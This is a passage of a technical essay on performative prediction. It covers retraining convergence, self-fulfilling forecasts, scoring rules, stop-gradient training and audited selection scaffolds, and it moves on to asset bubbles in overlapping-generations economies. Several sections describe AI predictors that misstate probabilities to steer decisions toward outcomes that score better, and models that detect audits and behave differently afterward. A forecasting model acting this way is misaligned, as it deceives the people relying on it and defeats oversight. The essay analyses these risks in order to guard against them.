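
In an example from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 1 + sθ, where θ is the prediction and s is the strength of its influence. With squared error, the best prediction for a known outcome is the outcome itself, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + sθ.

| Round | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
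| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 10 | 113.3 |
| Stable prediction | 2 | None | −2 |

At s = 1.5 there is still only one stable prediction, −2, but retraining moves away from it. Even starting at −2.1, retraining gives −2.15, then −2.225, and so on downwards. A unique stable prediction therefore does not guarantee convergence. The theorem's condition guarantees both uniqueness and convergence, but a predictor that fails it may still have just one stable prediction.

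The forecast's influence can still be large when the condition holds. In the example, the outcome would be 1 without any influence, and the stable prediction is 1/(1 − s), which is 2 when s is 0.5 and 10 when s is 0.9. When s is 0.9, nine tenths of the outcome comes from the forecast, even though the forecaster had no choice about which number to announce.

### The link to determinacy

The one-equation model from the first section, y(t) = a·E[y(t+1)] + x(t), works in much the same way. If two groups expect paths that never differ by more than 1, the actual paths that result never differ by more than |a|. When a lies between −1 and 1, the map from expected to actual paths is therefore a contraction, and only one bounded path can come true when everyone expects it. A central bank's rule with a slope of 1.5 meets this condition, since a is then 0.67, but a slope of 0.8 does not. The root in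 this model is 1/a, so the map is a contraction exactly when the root is explosive.

The argument covers only bounded paths. In the share example a is 0.952, but the bubble's price moves away from 100 without limit, so there is no largest gap for the map to shrink. Economists still need the ban on explosive paths to exclude the bubble.

The parallel breaks down once the past enters the model. Take

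y(t) = 1.2·E[y(t+1)] − 0.5·y(t−1)

The roots are 1.185 and −0.352, so there is one explosive root for one jump variable and the model is determinate, meaning it has a unique stable solution. But if people expect a path that alternates between 1 and −1, the outcomes alternate between 2.4 and −2.4. The map from expectations to outcomes enlarges the swings, so it is not a contraction, and a contraction test would wrongly raise doubts about this model.

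The retraining theorem also has no equivalent of an expected path, because outcomes respond only to the current model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe an extension by Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj in which outcomes also depend on past outcomes. Retraining then converges to a stable pair of model and outcome distribution if neither the model nor past outcomes affect current outcomes too strongly. Past outcomes are something like a predetermined variable here, but people still do not react to the predictions they expect to be made next year.

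### How much influence the founder's forecast can have

For a yes-or-no event such as a startup's success, the sensitivity is the steepest slope of the reaction function g. In the example of the founder with three self-consistent forecasts, g is steepest at a forecast of 0.66, where its slope is about 1.33. If the forecast has only partial influence λ, and the rest of the outcome follows the no-influence baseline, the steepest slope is 1.33λ. This is below 1 when λ is below about 0.75, so only one forecast is self-consistent, whatever the baseline.

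A forecaster just inside this limit can still be unreliable. At λ = 0.75, a baseline of 0.775 gives a forecast of 0.60, while a baseline of 0.7775 gives 0.70, so an error of a quarter of a percentage point in the baseline moves the forecast by ten points. At λ = 0.5, the baseline has to change by almost seven points to move the forecast that much. A sensible limit would therefore be well inside this one.

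The theorem is stricter than necessary for self-defeating forecasts, such as a traffic forecast that keeps drivers away, because a downward-sloping g never has more than one crossing. For a single probability with a continuous g, uniqueness only requires the slope to stay below 1 everywhere, and it can be negative. Steep downward slopes make retraining overshoot but don't affect uniqueness.

Using older data can correct some overshooting. If the traffic service, whose revisions alternated between 0.2 and 0.8, retrains on the average of its last two rounds, the forecasts run 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.35, 0.575, 0.5375 and eventually settle at 0.5. Khorsandi and colleagues proved that this kind of averaging raises the limit from 1 to about 1.155 in a related framework that measures changes in the data differently. Averaging does not help in the linear example when s is 1.5, because the older data contain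 the same upward drift.

### The only accurate forecast can have the worst score

A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after counting its own effect on outcomes. It is stable if no other prediction would do better on the outcomes that have already occurred. The difference matters even when the forecaster's influence is weak enough for retraining to converge.

Suppose announcing a forecast p makes the probability of an event 0.5 + 0.75(p − 0.5). The slope, 0.75, is less than 1, so 0.5 is the only stable forecast and repeated retraining converges to it.

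| Forecast announced | Actual probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.219 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The stable forecast, 0.5, is the only accurate one, and it has the worst score. Announcing 1 overstates the probability by 12.5 points, but it also makes the event easier to predict, so the average error is half that of the stable forecast. If the forecaster then retrains repeatedly, its forecasts fall to 0.875, 0.781 and 0.711 as they approach 0.5, and its score gets worse every round.

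*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that this can happen when ε is between γ/2β and γ/β, a range in which retraining still converges. Its example uses an artificial loss, but the table has the same threshold with ordinary squared error. If the slope were 0.4 instead of 0.75, 0.5 would be both stable and optimal. The 2020 paper proved that stable and optimal predictions lie within a certain distance of each other, but in the 2021 paper's example that distance is larger than the whole range of possible error, so the guarantee is uninformative.

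They treat the poor score as a reason to look for optimal predictions. For a public forecaster, it is also a reason to be careful about what to reward. A cap on influence leaves only one self-consistent forecast, but a system that maximises its score may not announce it. To get the accurate forecast, developers would have to treat past outcomes as given during training, as retraining does, and never reward the system for having changed them.

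### When people act on a cutoff

The theorem assumes that a small change in the prediction has a small effect. Many institutions instead act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, assign help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes earlier research that found a jump in graduation rates at that cutoff. If two predictions on either side of a cutoff differ by 0.001 and the outcomes differ by 0.1, the sensitivity is at least 100. This lower bound grows without limit as the two predictions get closer together, so no finite ε can bound the sensitivity.

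A cutoff can also leave no stable prediction, as with the startup whose rival reacts to the forecast. In a simpler example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo's remedy is again to randomise, this time among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have done better, on average, on the outcomes the mixture produced.

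They prove that any "no-regret" learning method produces such a mixture, however people react. A method has no regret if its average loss eventually gets arbitrarily close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. One such method is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. In the cutoff example, its predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and settle around one half.

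This guarantees that a stable mixture exists, but not that there is only one. Suppose the founder's forecaster again tosses a coin to decide between announcing 0.1 and 0.9. Its average squared error is 0.09, while the best single forecast for the combined outcomes, 0.5, would have an error of 0.25, so the coin toss qualifies as a stable mixture. The coin toss is also a sunspot, so the definition solves the problem of missing forecasts by admitting the kind of arbitrary forecast that macroeconomists want to exclude.

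### Finding the stable prediction near the limit

A stable prediction may be hard to find even when one exists. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that the difficulty rises sharply once εβ/γ passes 1. Just above 1, finding a stable prediction is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists think there is unlikely to be an efficient general method for finding one. The result holds even with squared error and linear influence, but it concerns models with many parameters. For a single probability, anyone who knows g can plot it and look for the crossings.

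When ρ is at or below the limit of 1, a stable model can be found with few deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give a method that finds a stable mixture after putting only a small number of models into use, and the average of the models in that mixture is then itself a stable model. This is useful for a large platform that collects plenty of data every day but can change its model only a few dozen times a year. With their method, halving the tolerated error adds a roughly fixed number of deployments, whereas the earlier approach multiplied the number.

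Their result includes ρ = 1, where the linear example has no stable prediction. The two are consistent because their method limits predictions to a bounded range, and a stable prediction only has to be the best one in that range. If predictions had to lie between 0 and 10, retraining at s = 1 would raise the prediction to 10 and keep it there. That prediction would be stable but wrong, because the outcome would be 11.

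### Measuring the influence

Enforcing a limit on ε requires estimating it first. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how outcomes change when different models are deployed. Trying many models on real people is slow and expensive, and can be unethical, so most experiments use real data but invent how people react to the model.

Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with 18,357 credit records. They assumed that applicants could change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the forecaster had little influence on these features and failed to converge when it had a lot. A slower version that takes one small step per round also converged when the influence was small, although none of the values they tried was low enough for their theorem to guarantee it. The theoretical limit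 was therefore stricter than necessary, at least in that simulation.

A forecaster's past data can make its influence look safer than it is. If the founder's forecaster has always announced about 0.1, its data come from a part of g where the slope is 0.49, and they would not show that the slope is 1.33 at 0.66. To find that steeper slope, the forecaster would have to announce other numbers. If it announced 0.6 or 0.7 at random to similar startups, about 54% of the first group and 67% of the second would succeed. It would take about 1,800 startups in each group to put the estimated slope two standard errors above 1, and most of these founders would have received a forecast that the experimenters knew might be wrong.

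### Ways to reduce influence, and their costs

Withholding the forecast from some people lowers its average effect, but the average can mislead. Suppose every founder has a 40% chance of success without a forecast, and the system gives forecasts to 70% of founders and retrains on everyone's results. Its only stable forecast is about 25%. Founders who read it succeed about 18% of the time, while the rest succeed 40% of the time, so the forecast matches the success rate of the whole group but not that of either subgroup.

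Delay does not solve the problem either. In the linear example with s = 1.5, if only half the population reacts in each round, retraining multiplies the distance from −2 by 1.25 per round instead of 1.5, so the predictions still move away from −2. Rounding the forecast, or publishing only "low", "medium" and "high", creates new cutoffs, and the outcome can jump at each of them.

Developers can also add a penalty on large predictions to the loss, which raises γ and makes the theorem's condition easier to meet. With s = 1.5, adding θ² to the squared error halves every retrained prediction, so retraining converges to 2. The outcome is then 1 + 1.5·2 = 4, twice what the system predicted. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such penalties can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In this example, retraining could not reach the accurate prediction, and the penalty replaced it with a reachable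 one that is badly wrong.

Changing how people use the forecast avoids these errors. Investors could give it a fixed weight alongside their own evidence, and schools could increase help gradually as predicted risk rises, without a cutoff. This is the closest equivalent of the Taylor principle, because it changes the feedback and the forecast can still be accurate. But people also respond less when the forecast contains information they didn't have. If it reflects a serious flaw in the founder's business, investors who give it little weight will lose more money.

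That drawback is easier to justify when forecasts reinforce themselves, as they do for startups, share prices and bank runs. A flood warning is useful because people act on it, which makes deaths less likely. Limiting its influence would lead to more deaths, and there are no rival self-consistent forecasts to remove.

A cap also has to account for the combined influence of all forecasters. Farina and Perdomo cite a condition from Adhyyan Narang and colleagues for several predictors that affect the same outcomes: the squares of the predictors' individual εβ/γ ratios must add up to less than 1. Two predictors with ratios of 0.7 meet this condition because their squares add up to 0.98, but a third such predictor would raise the total to 1.47.

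The forecaster does not control most of this. In the founder's case, suppose λ is the share of investors who heed the forecast. If 60% heed it, the system has one self-consistent answer for every baseline. If a good reputation then raises the share to 80%, some baselines will have three, even though nobody has changed the system.

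## Fixing the rule that picks among self-consistent forecasts

When everyone heeds the forecast, the founder's question has three self-consistent answers, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and something has to pick one. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that even a purely predictive AI may in effect be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a model whose prediction of a stock market fall leads its users to sell, which causes the fall. Its developers asked only for a forecast, but the model has selected one future over another on grounds nobody has examined.

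Researchers have proposed changing the predictor's reward, having a separate program choose the forecast, and reporting a set instead of a single number. These proposals differ in which forecasts they exclude, who controls the rule, and how the predictor can influence it.

### Why a reward for accuracy can produce an inaccurate forecast

Under squared error, the only self-consistent forecast can score worse than an inaccurate one, as shown in the previous section. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the same can happen under every strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting what it believes.

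Suppose that announcing a forecast p makes the probability of success q = 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7). The only self-consistent forecast is 0.7. The average squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the actual probability, (p − q)², plus the variance of the outcome, q(1 − q).

| Forecast | Actual probability | Error from inaccuracy | Error from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
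| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.0056 | 0.1994 | 0.2050 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.2100 |

The best forecast by this score is 0.8, which overstates the chance of success by 7.5 percentage points. The penalty for the overstatement is small, and the overstatement makes success more likely, so the outcome is easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper limit on the error. With squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast misses the actual probability by at most the steepest slope of the reaction function times the forecast's distance from 0.5. Here that limit is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, exactly the error in the table. Such errors are normal. If the reaction function were drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast would have zero probability of being exactly accurate, leaving aside forecasts of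 complete certainty.

The founder's case is worse. Announcing a probability of 1 makes success 95% likely, and announcing 0 makes it 5% likely. Both forecasts have an average squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the best of her self-consistent forecasts. A forecaster that minimised this error would tell her that success was either certain or impossible.

For a yes-or-no question, a suitably designed scoring rule can make the error in the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily small, provided the slope of the reaction function has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such rules must penalise errors very unevenly across the range of forecasts. To keep errors below one percentage point with slopes of up to 1, their rule would penalise the same small misstatement at least thousands of times more heavily near 2/3 than near 1/2. A model trained with it might learn to forecast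 well only in part of the range. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Even where such a rule works, it favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. One version would lead the founder's forecaster to about 0.9 and the opposite version would lead it to about 0.1, so whoever writes the scoring formula chooses between them, perhaps without noticing.

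*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes another remedy, which is to score only the inaccuracy, not the unpredictability. Nobody observes the actual probability, so the score has to be an unbiased estimate of the gap between it and the forecast. For instance, if two similar startups receive the same forecast and do not affect each other, the product of the two forecast errors equals the squared gap on average. This score ranks 0.7 above 0.8 in the table. In the founder's case, it makes 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 equally good and everything else worse. This is an improvement, but the predictor can still pick any of the three.

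### Forecasting each possible reaction

A forecaster can also avoid the choice by predicting what would follow from each reaction. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many Covid cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases, so neither forecast can be right. A forecast that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it is right whatever policymakers do, because the forecast affects the number of cases only through their decision.

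The forecaster may still lie to influence that decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. One action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If it reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

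Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the other's. Steering the decision-maker to a more predictable action then raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains. Lying together also fails, because one forecaster can gain by telling the truth. If both claim 20% for the first action and one switches to the true figure of 50%, a decision-maker who acts on the more favourable report takes the first action, and the honest forecaster can expect to beat the other by 0.22. Hudson proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can guarantee honest forecasts for the best action and get the decision-maker to choose it.

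The proof assumes that both forecasters have the same information. In toy experiments with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson relaxed this assumption by making one model produce two slightly different predictions, and zero-sum training still improved its accuracy. Without zero-sum scoring, the model predicted the chosen action's outcome better but became less accurate about the actions overall, because it learned to influence which action was chosen.

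For the founder, the system might report the chance of success with full funding and with none. This works if the listed decisions capture every way the forecast can affect the startup. If a pessimistic forecast also makes her engineers leave, it is still partly self-fulfilling. Hudson's similar example is a list of restaurants that omits the dishes, so a forecast could still influence what the diner orders. If each investor will invest only when the others do, there are two stable outcomes even with an honest pair of forecasts, and the investors have to coordinate on one themselves.

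### Treating the outcome as given during training

Developers usually train a model through many small changes, each in the direction that would improve its score. A change can improve the score by moving the forecast closer to the outcome or by moving the outcome. A "stop-gradient" treats the outcome as given, so training ignores the second effect. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that forecasts trained this way can normally settle only where they are self-consistent. In the example with the slope of 0.25, training that starts at 0.8 therefore ends at 0.7, as repeated retraining would.

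Even with the stop-gradient, which self-consistent forecast the founder gets depends on whether training starts below or above 0.8, as it does with repeated revision. If a random seed sets the starting point, the forecast depends on a number unrelated to her startup, which is in effect a sunspot drawn once, before training. Treutlein and Hudson still consider such a system safer than one that optimises its choice of forecast, because nothing steers it towards a particular future. That is a good reason to prefer it when every self-consistent forecast is harmless, but not when some are disastrous.

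Developers can also undo the block by accident. Suppose they train twenty versions of a model with the outcome held fixed, then release the one with the best record on live forecasts. In the earlier table, a version that announced 0.8 would beat one that announced 0.7. Treutlein and Hudson describe this problem for automated searches over training settings. Hudson adds that it can also come from competition between companies, or from models that search for the best-scoring answer.

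Training only on historical data does not settle the matter either, because that data contains no cases in which the new system's forecasts changed the outcome. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that developers therefore cannot tell from such data whether a system will ignore its influence on outcomes or use it.

### Giving the choice to an audited program

The 2026 version of the Scientist AI, as noted earlier, leaves the choice among consistent forecasts to a program outside the predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold. A candidate forecast q is consistent if

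q = Q(success | the startup, do(announcement = q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" marks the announcement as an intervention. The scaffold looks for values of q that satisfy this equation. If there are none, it can take a value that comes close. If there are several, it has to choose by "explicit, audited criteria", and the same requirement covers decisions to withhold an answer.

The acceptable criteria include how closely a candidate satisfies the equation, calibration on fixed data, a fixed set of tests, and a lower predicted probability of a harm the designers have named. The founder's three answers all satisfy the equation exactly, so the first criterion cannot separate them. Calibration on past data probably cannot either, since the same predictor produced all three, and that leaves the predicted probability of harm as the way to choose among them.

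Suppose investors put in $10 million after a forecast of 0.9 and $500,000 after a forecast of 0.1. If the harm to avoid is the startup's failure, its probability is 10% after the first forecast and 90% after the second, so the program announces 0.9. If the harm is a loss of more than $1 million, the probabilities are 10% and zero, so the program announces 0.1. Both criteria are easy to write down and audit. Rubi and Johannes object to this kind of selection in general, because deciding which forecast is "better" brings back the problem of specifying human values, which researchers had hoped to avoid by building systems that only answer questions. An audit is useful because it makes that decision visible, but somebody still has to decide which forecast is better.

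The predictor also supplies the harm estimates. If it puts the risk at 3% after one forecast and 4% after the other, an error of just over one percentage point can reverse the choice. Bengio and colleagues forbid rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers, so training does not encourage errors that favour one future. They add that serious harm would require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but one small error can change which forecast is chosen when the estimated risks are this close.

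*Conditioning Predictive Models* also warns that if people act only on forecasts whose consequences look good to them, a model that optimises its choice of forecast has an incentive to search for futures that look good to observers, whether or not they are good. Separating the predictor from the scaffold guards against this only while the scaffold's choices stay out of training. If developers rewarded the predictor for producing the candidates that the scaffold chose, the incentive would return.

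### Reporting a set fixed by a formula

Heitzig would leave nothing to choose. The system reports a set of probabilities, and a mathematical rule determines the set in advance.

Heitzig requires the reported set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result when readers act on some part of it. These parts include the empty set, which stands for a refusal to answer. The system reports the smallest set that meets this condition. Heitzig allows for readers who narrow the set down because requiring only that the set contain the actual probability after people read it is too weak. The set containing only 0.1 would qualify, as would the set containing only 0.9 and the useless answer "anything from 0 to 1".

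For the founder, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Start with no answer. Success then has its baseline probability of 0.4, so 0.4 must be in the set.
2. If readers act on 0.4, the probability becomes 0.31, so add 0.31.
3. Readers could now act on 0.31 alone, which gives 0.23, or on both numbers, which gives 0.27. Add these too.
4. Continue until nothing new appears, and include any value that the numbers approach without reaching.

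The figure of 0.27 relies on an assumption in Heitzig's example that a wider range unsettles people and pulls the outcome back towards 0.4. Because a larger set can only add possible reactions, the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists, even if the reaction function has jumps.

The smallest set in Heitzig's example covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40. It contains the self-consistent forecast 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because the calculation starts at 0.4 and never gets past 0.8. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that starts with the baseline and all three self-consistent forecasts, and it gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

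A set with isolated points is awkward to report, so Heitzig considers a version that allows only intervals. He proves that the answer then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that repeated revision would reach from there. The theorem requires that the reaction function is continuous and never slopes downwards, and that announcing a range never causes a reaction outside those its individual values would cause. The founder's example breaks the last condition, but the same calculation still gives an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Revision takes the lower end from 0.40 to 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and eventually 0.10.

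The answer depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Smallest interval |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| 0.79 | 0.10 to 0.79 |
| 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.90 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 to 0.90 |

Changing the baseline by two points turns a vague warning into a confident endorsement. Heitzig argues that leaving out the other self-consistent forecasts is correct because someone who starts from the baseline would not reach them. This is reasonable at 0.40, but at 0.79 it relies heavily on an estimate of a situation that the founder is not in. The even-handed version avoids this by including all three forecasts, but its answer is much wider. A wide answer also affects the outcome. In Heitzig's example, a founder who reads "0.10 to 0.90" has a 41% chance of success.

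In this scheme, the predictor only estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and a separate search computes the set. Developers can grade the predictor on accuracy alone. The predictor could still influence the result through its estimates, because developers can check only the estimate for the answer the system actually gives. Heitzig lists estimating reactions to all the other answers as an open problem. He also proposes his rule as a tie-break for the Scientist AI, but notes that its scaffold releases a single output. If the founder needs one number, someone has to make a further choice from within the set.

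### Where a fundamentals-only rule fits

A fundamentals-only rule would let the forecast depend only on the facts that determine the reaction function and the baseline. This would exclude dependence on the random seed or the coin toss. It would still allow a system that always announces 0.9, so it must be combined with a rule that selects one forecast.

Heitzig's rule fits McCallum's criterion well because it uses only the baseline and people's reactions. The harm criterion fits less well, because the size of the investors' possible loss may not affect whether the startup succeeds. If it doesn't, a forecast that depends on it uses an extraneous variable in McCallum's sense. Designers could add harm to the permitted inputs, and probably should for dangerous questions, but the rule would then rest partly on a value judgement.

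Rubi and Johannes suggest something close to a fundamentals-only rule. Developers substitute a fixed prior or a simpler forecaster's output wherever the system's own forecast would appear in its model of the world. If the substitute is always 0.4, the system works out the founder's chance after an announcement of 0.4 and reports 0.31. This gives only one answer, and the system never has to search for a self-consistent one. The answer is inaccurate, though, because the founder's chance falls to 0.23 once she reads it. The choice of substitute also matters, and Rubi and Johannes don't specify which to use.

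Other forecasters complicate any such rule. Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies that each build a system that ignores its own influence and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each system treats the other's published forecast as a fact about the world. If both keep updating, they can settle only on a forecast that is consistent with its own effects, which each design was meant to avoid. A strict rule would have to exclude rival forecasts that respond to the system's own, even though they may contain real information.

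| Rule | Founder's answer | What settles it | How the predictor could bend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best squared-error score | 0 or 1 | The predictor | It already has a free choice |
| Score for inaccuracy only | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 | The predictor | It already has a free choice |
| Forecast for each decision, with zero-sum scores | One probability per decision | The investors | Through effects that the listed decisions omit |
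| Stop-gradient | Usually 0.1 or 0.9 | Where training starts | Through later selection on live results |
| Lowest predicted harm | Depends on the harm | Whoever defines the harm | Through its harm estimates |
| Smallest interval | 0.10 to 0.40 | A formula | Through its estimates of the baseline and reactions |
| Fixed substitute of 0.4 | 0.31 | Whoever sets the substitute | Through its estimate of the reaction to 0.4 |

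### Checking compliance

An auditor can test a fundamentals-only rule by changing inputs and watching the forecast:

1. **Change what should not matter.** Keep the facts about the startup fixed and vary the wording, the language, the order of the documents or a reported coin toss. Bengio and colleagues recommend similar tests with paraphrases, translations and pairs of nearly identical questions, in their case to check that the predictor understands statements as intended. Models often vary a little between runs, so the auditor first has to measure how much the forecast moves when nothing changes.
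2. **Retrain from other random seeds.** If some copies answer 0.1 and others 0.9, the starting point is deciding the forecast.
3. **Change what should matter.** If better facts raise the reaction function, the founder's low and high forecasts should both rise, as they did in the earlier calculation. A forecast that stays put is not tracking fundamentals.
4. **Repeat the selection.** Ask the predictor for its estimates after many hypothetical announcements, apply the published rule on a separate computer, and compare the result with what the system announced.

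The fourth test would catch a system that always picks the highest self-consistent forecast, unless the estimates were skewed, but the first three would not. A large movement in the first test also doesn't prove that the system prefers one forecast. If the baseline is close to 0.8, a change of wording that shifts the estimated baseline by one point can switch the answer between the low forecast and the high one.

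Cases with no reason to favour either outcome can expose a predictor's hidden preference. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves one step up or down at a time. The published forecast influences the direction so strongly that any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward step is self-consistent. Up and down are otherwise mirror images, so a predictor that leans towards "up" by 10 points when the number is at −3 must lean towards "down" by 10 points at +3. A predictor that leaned towards "up" at both, to bring the number to 5, would fail this test. The test would not catch a predictor that drew the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

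Few real questions are this symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly confirm from a system's answers alone that training never favoured particular consequences. They also cite evidence that AI models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, so a model might ignore a coin toss during the audit and follow it afterwards. Their ban on rewarding consequences covers the training objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep. To check compliance, an auditor would need the training code and the records of why developers released one version and discarded the others.

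## Checking whether the excluded outcomes were better

A forecaster could pass every audit in the last section and still leave everybody worse off, because in some economies the forecast that a fundamentals-only rule excludes is better for everyone. The word "fundamental" describes what a forecast depends on, regardless of how well people live if they believe it.

### A worthless token that helps everyone

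Suppose people live for two periods, and in every period one young person and one old person are alive. Each person receives 3 units of food when young and 1 when old, and food cannot be stored. A person's utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of what they eat in each period, so they would like to spread their food more evenly. The young cannot lend to the old, who will die before they can repay. Everyone therefore eats 3 and then 1, for a utility of ln 3 + ln 1 = 1.10.

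Now suppose the first old person has a token that pays nothing and has no use. If young people always expect to resell it for 1 unit of food, each will pay 1 unit for it. Each then eats 2 units in both periods, which raises their utility to 1.39, and the first old person eats 2 units instead of 1. No one loses, because there is always another young buyer. If everyone knew which generation would be the last, its young person would refuse the token, and so would every earlier one.

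Paul Samuelson introduced economies of this kind in 1958. *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations* (Tirole, 1985) explains that economists have known since then that intrinsically useless money can have a positive price in them. The token's fundamental value is zero, so its whole price is a bubble. A forecaster who allowed only fundamental values would predict a price of zero, and if people believed the forecast, they would go back to eating 3 and 1.

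The transversality condition does not exclude this bubble, because every holder sells the token and consumes the proceeds. McCallum's criterion does not clearly exclude it either, because a constant price of 1 needs no more state variables than a constant price of 0.

### The paths that come in with it

A young person is willing to hold the token at today's price p(t) if the next price is

p(t+1) = p(t) / (3 − 2·p(t))

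A price of 1 repeats itself, but a price of 0.9 leads to 0.75, then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1.

| Period | Price of the token | Lifetime utility of that period's young person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.10 |

Any other starting price between 0 and 1 also begins a self-consistent path, along which the price decays toward zero. Allowing bubbles therefore admits a continuum of forecasts along with the good one. Nobody is worse off on these paths than at a price of zero, because a young person can always decline to buy. But everyone is worse off than at a constant price of 1, and the loss grows with each generation.

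Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. A price of 1.1 must be followed by 1.375 and then by 5.5, which is more than a young person owns. If the token then becomes worthless, the person who paid 1.375 for it has a utility of only 0.49.

The earlier tests favour the bubble here. Near a price of 0 the root is 1/3, so there are many stable solutions. Near a price of 1 the root is 3, so a solver would report a unique stable solution. Learning also favours the bubble. If people expect a price of 0.1 next period, the token is worth 0.25 today. If they revise their forecast to 0.25, it is worth 0.5, and further revisions raise it to 0.75 and then 0.9, which is the table read from the bottom up. The price stays at its fundamental value of zero only if nobody ever expects the token to be worth anything.

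### When people can save in machines

The young in the token economy have nothing else to invest in. Tirole's model adds productive capital and a growing population, and whether a bubble improves the outcome depends on the interest rate that would prevail without bubbles. If this rate is above population growth, no bubble can exist, because a bubble has to grow at the rate of interest and would eventually exceed what the young can afford. If it is below population growth, bubbles can exist, and only the equilibrium in which the bubble grows as fast as the economy is efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could help one generation without hurting another.

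The bubble helps by reducing investment. Suppose machines earn 1% a year after wear and tear, while the population grows by 3%. An economy with 100 machines must build three more each year to keep the number per worker constant, but its machines earn only enough to pay for one. If people hold some of their savings in tokens instead of machines, the economy can maintain fewer machines per worker and consume more in every period.

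Tirole also describes how bubbles can waste resources. If the bubble is on a useless ore, people will spend effort digging up more of it. If it is on something useful, such as oil, the owners may hold it for the capital gain and never burn it.

*Asset Bubbles and Endogenous Growth* reaches a much less favourable conclusion. In its model, productivity growth depends on investment within the economy, and a bubble slows that growth by diverting savings from productive investment. All generations born after the bubble appears are worse off, though whoever owned the asset at the start gains by selling it. The same forecast of a high price is therefore good for everyone in one model and bad for nearly everyone in another. Choosing between the models requires knowing how much today's investment raises the productivity of later workers, which is hard to measure.

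### Economies in which every equilibrium has a bubble

In the token economy, a rule that prices must equal fundamental values at least gives an answer. Hirano and Toda (2023), in *Bubble Necessity Theorem*, describe economies in which it gives none, because the price exceeds the value of the dividends in every equilibrium. Their condition is

R < G_d < G

G is the factor by which young people's incomes grow each period in the long run, and G_d is the corresponding factor for the asset's dividends. R is the return on savings that would prevail if people consumed their own incomes. The actual interest rate will be higher.

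The token does not meet this condition, because an asset that never pays anything can always have a price of zero. Suppose a plot of land replaces the token and yields 0.01 units of food each period.

| Asset | Income growth per period | Self-consistent prices | Value of future dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | None | Any starting price from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Land | None | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Land | 2% | One path, starting near 1.005 and growing by about 2% a period | About 0.4 at first, rising towards 0.5 |

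Without growth, the interest rate is 0.01/1.005, or just under 1%, and at that rate the dividends are worth exactly 1.005. Adding a tiny dividend therefore eliminates the bubble, which had made up the entire price. It also rules out the decaying paths, because they would eventually require a negative price.

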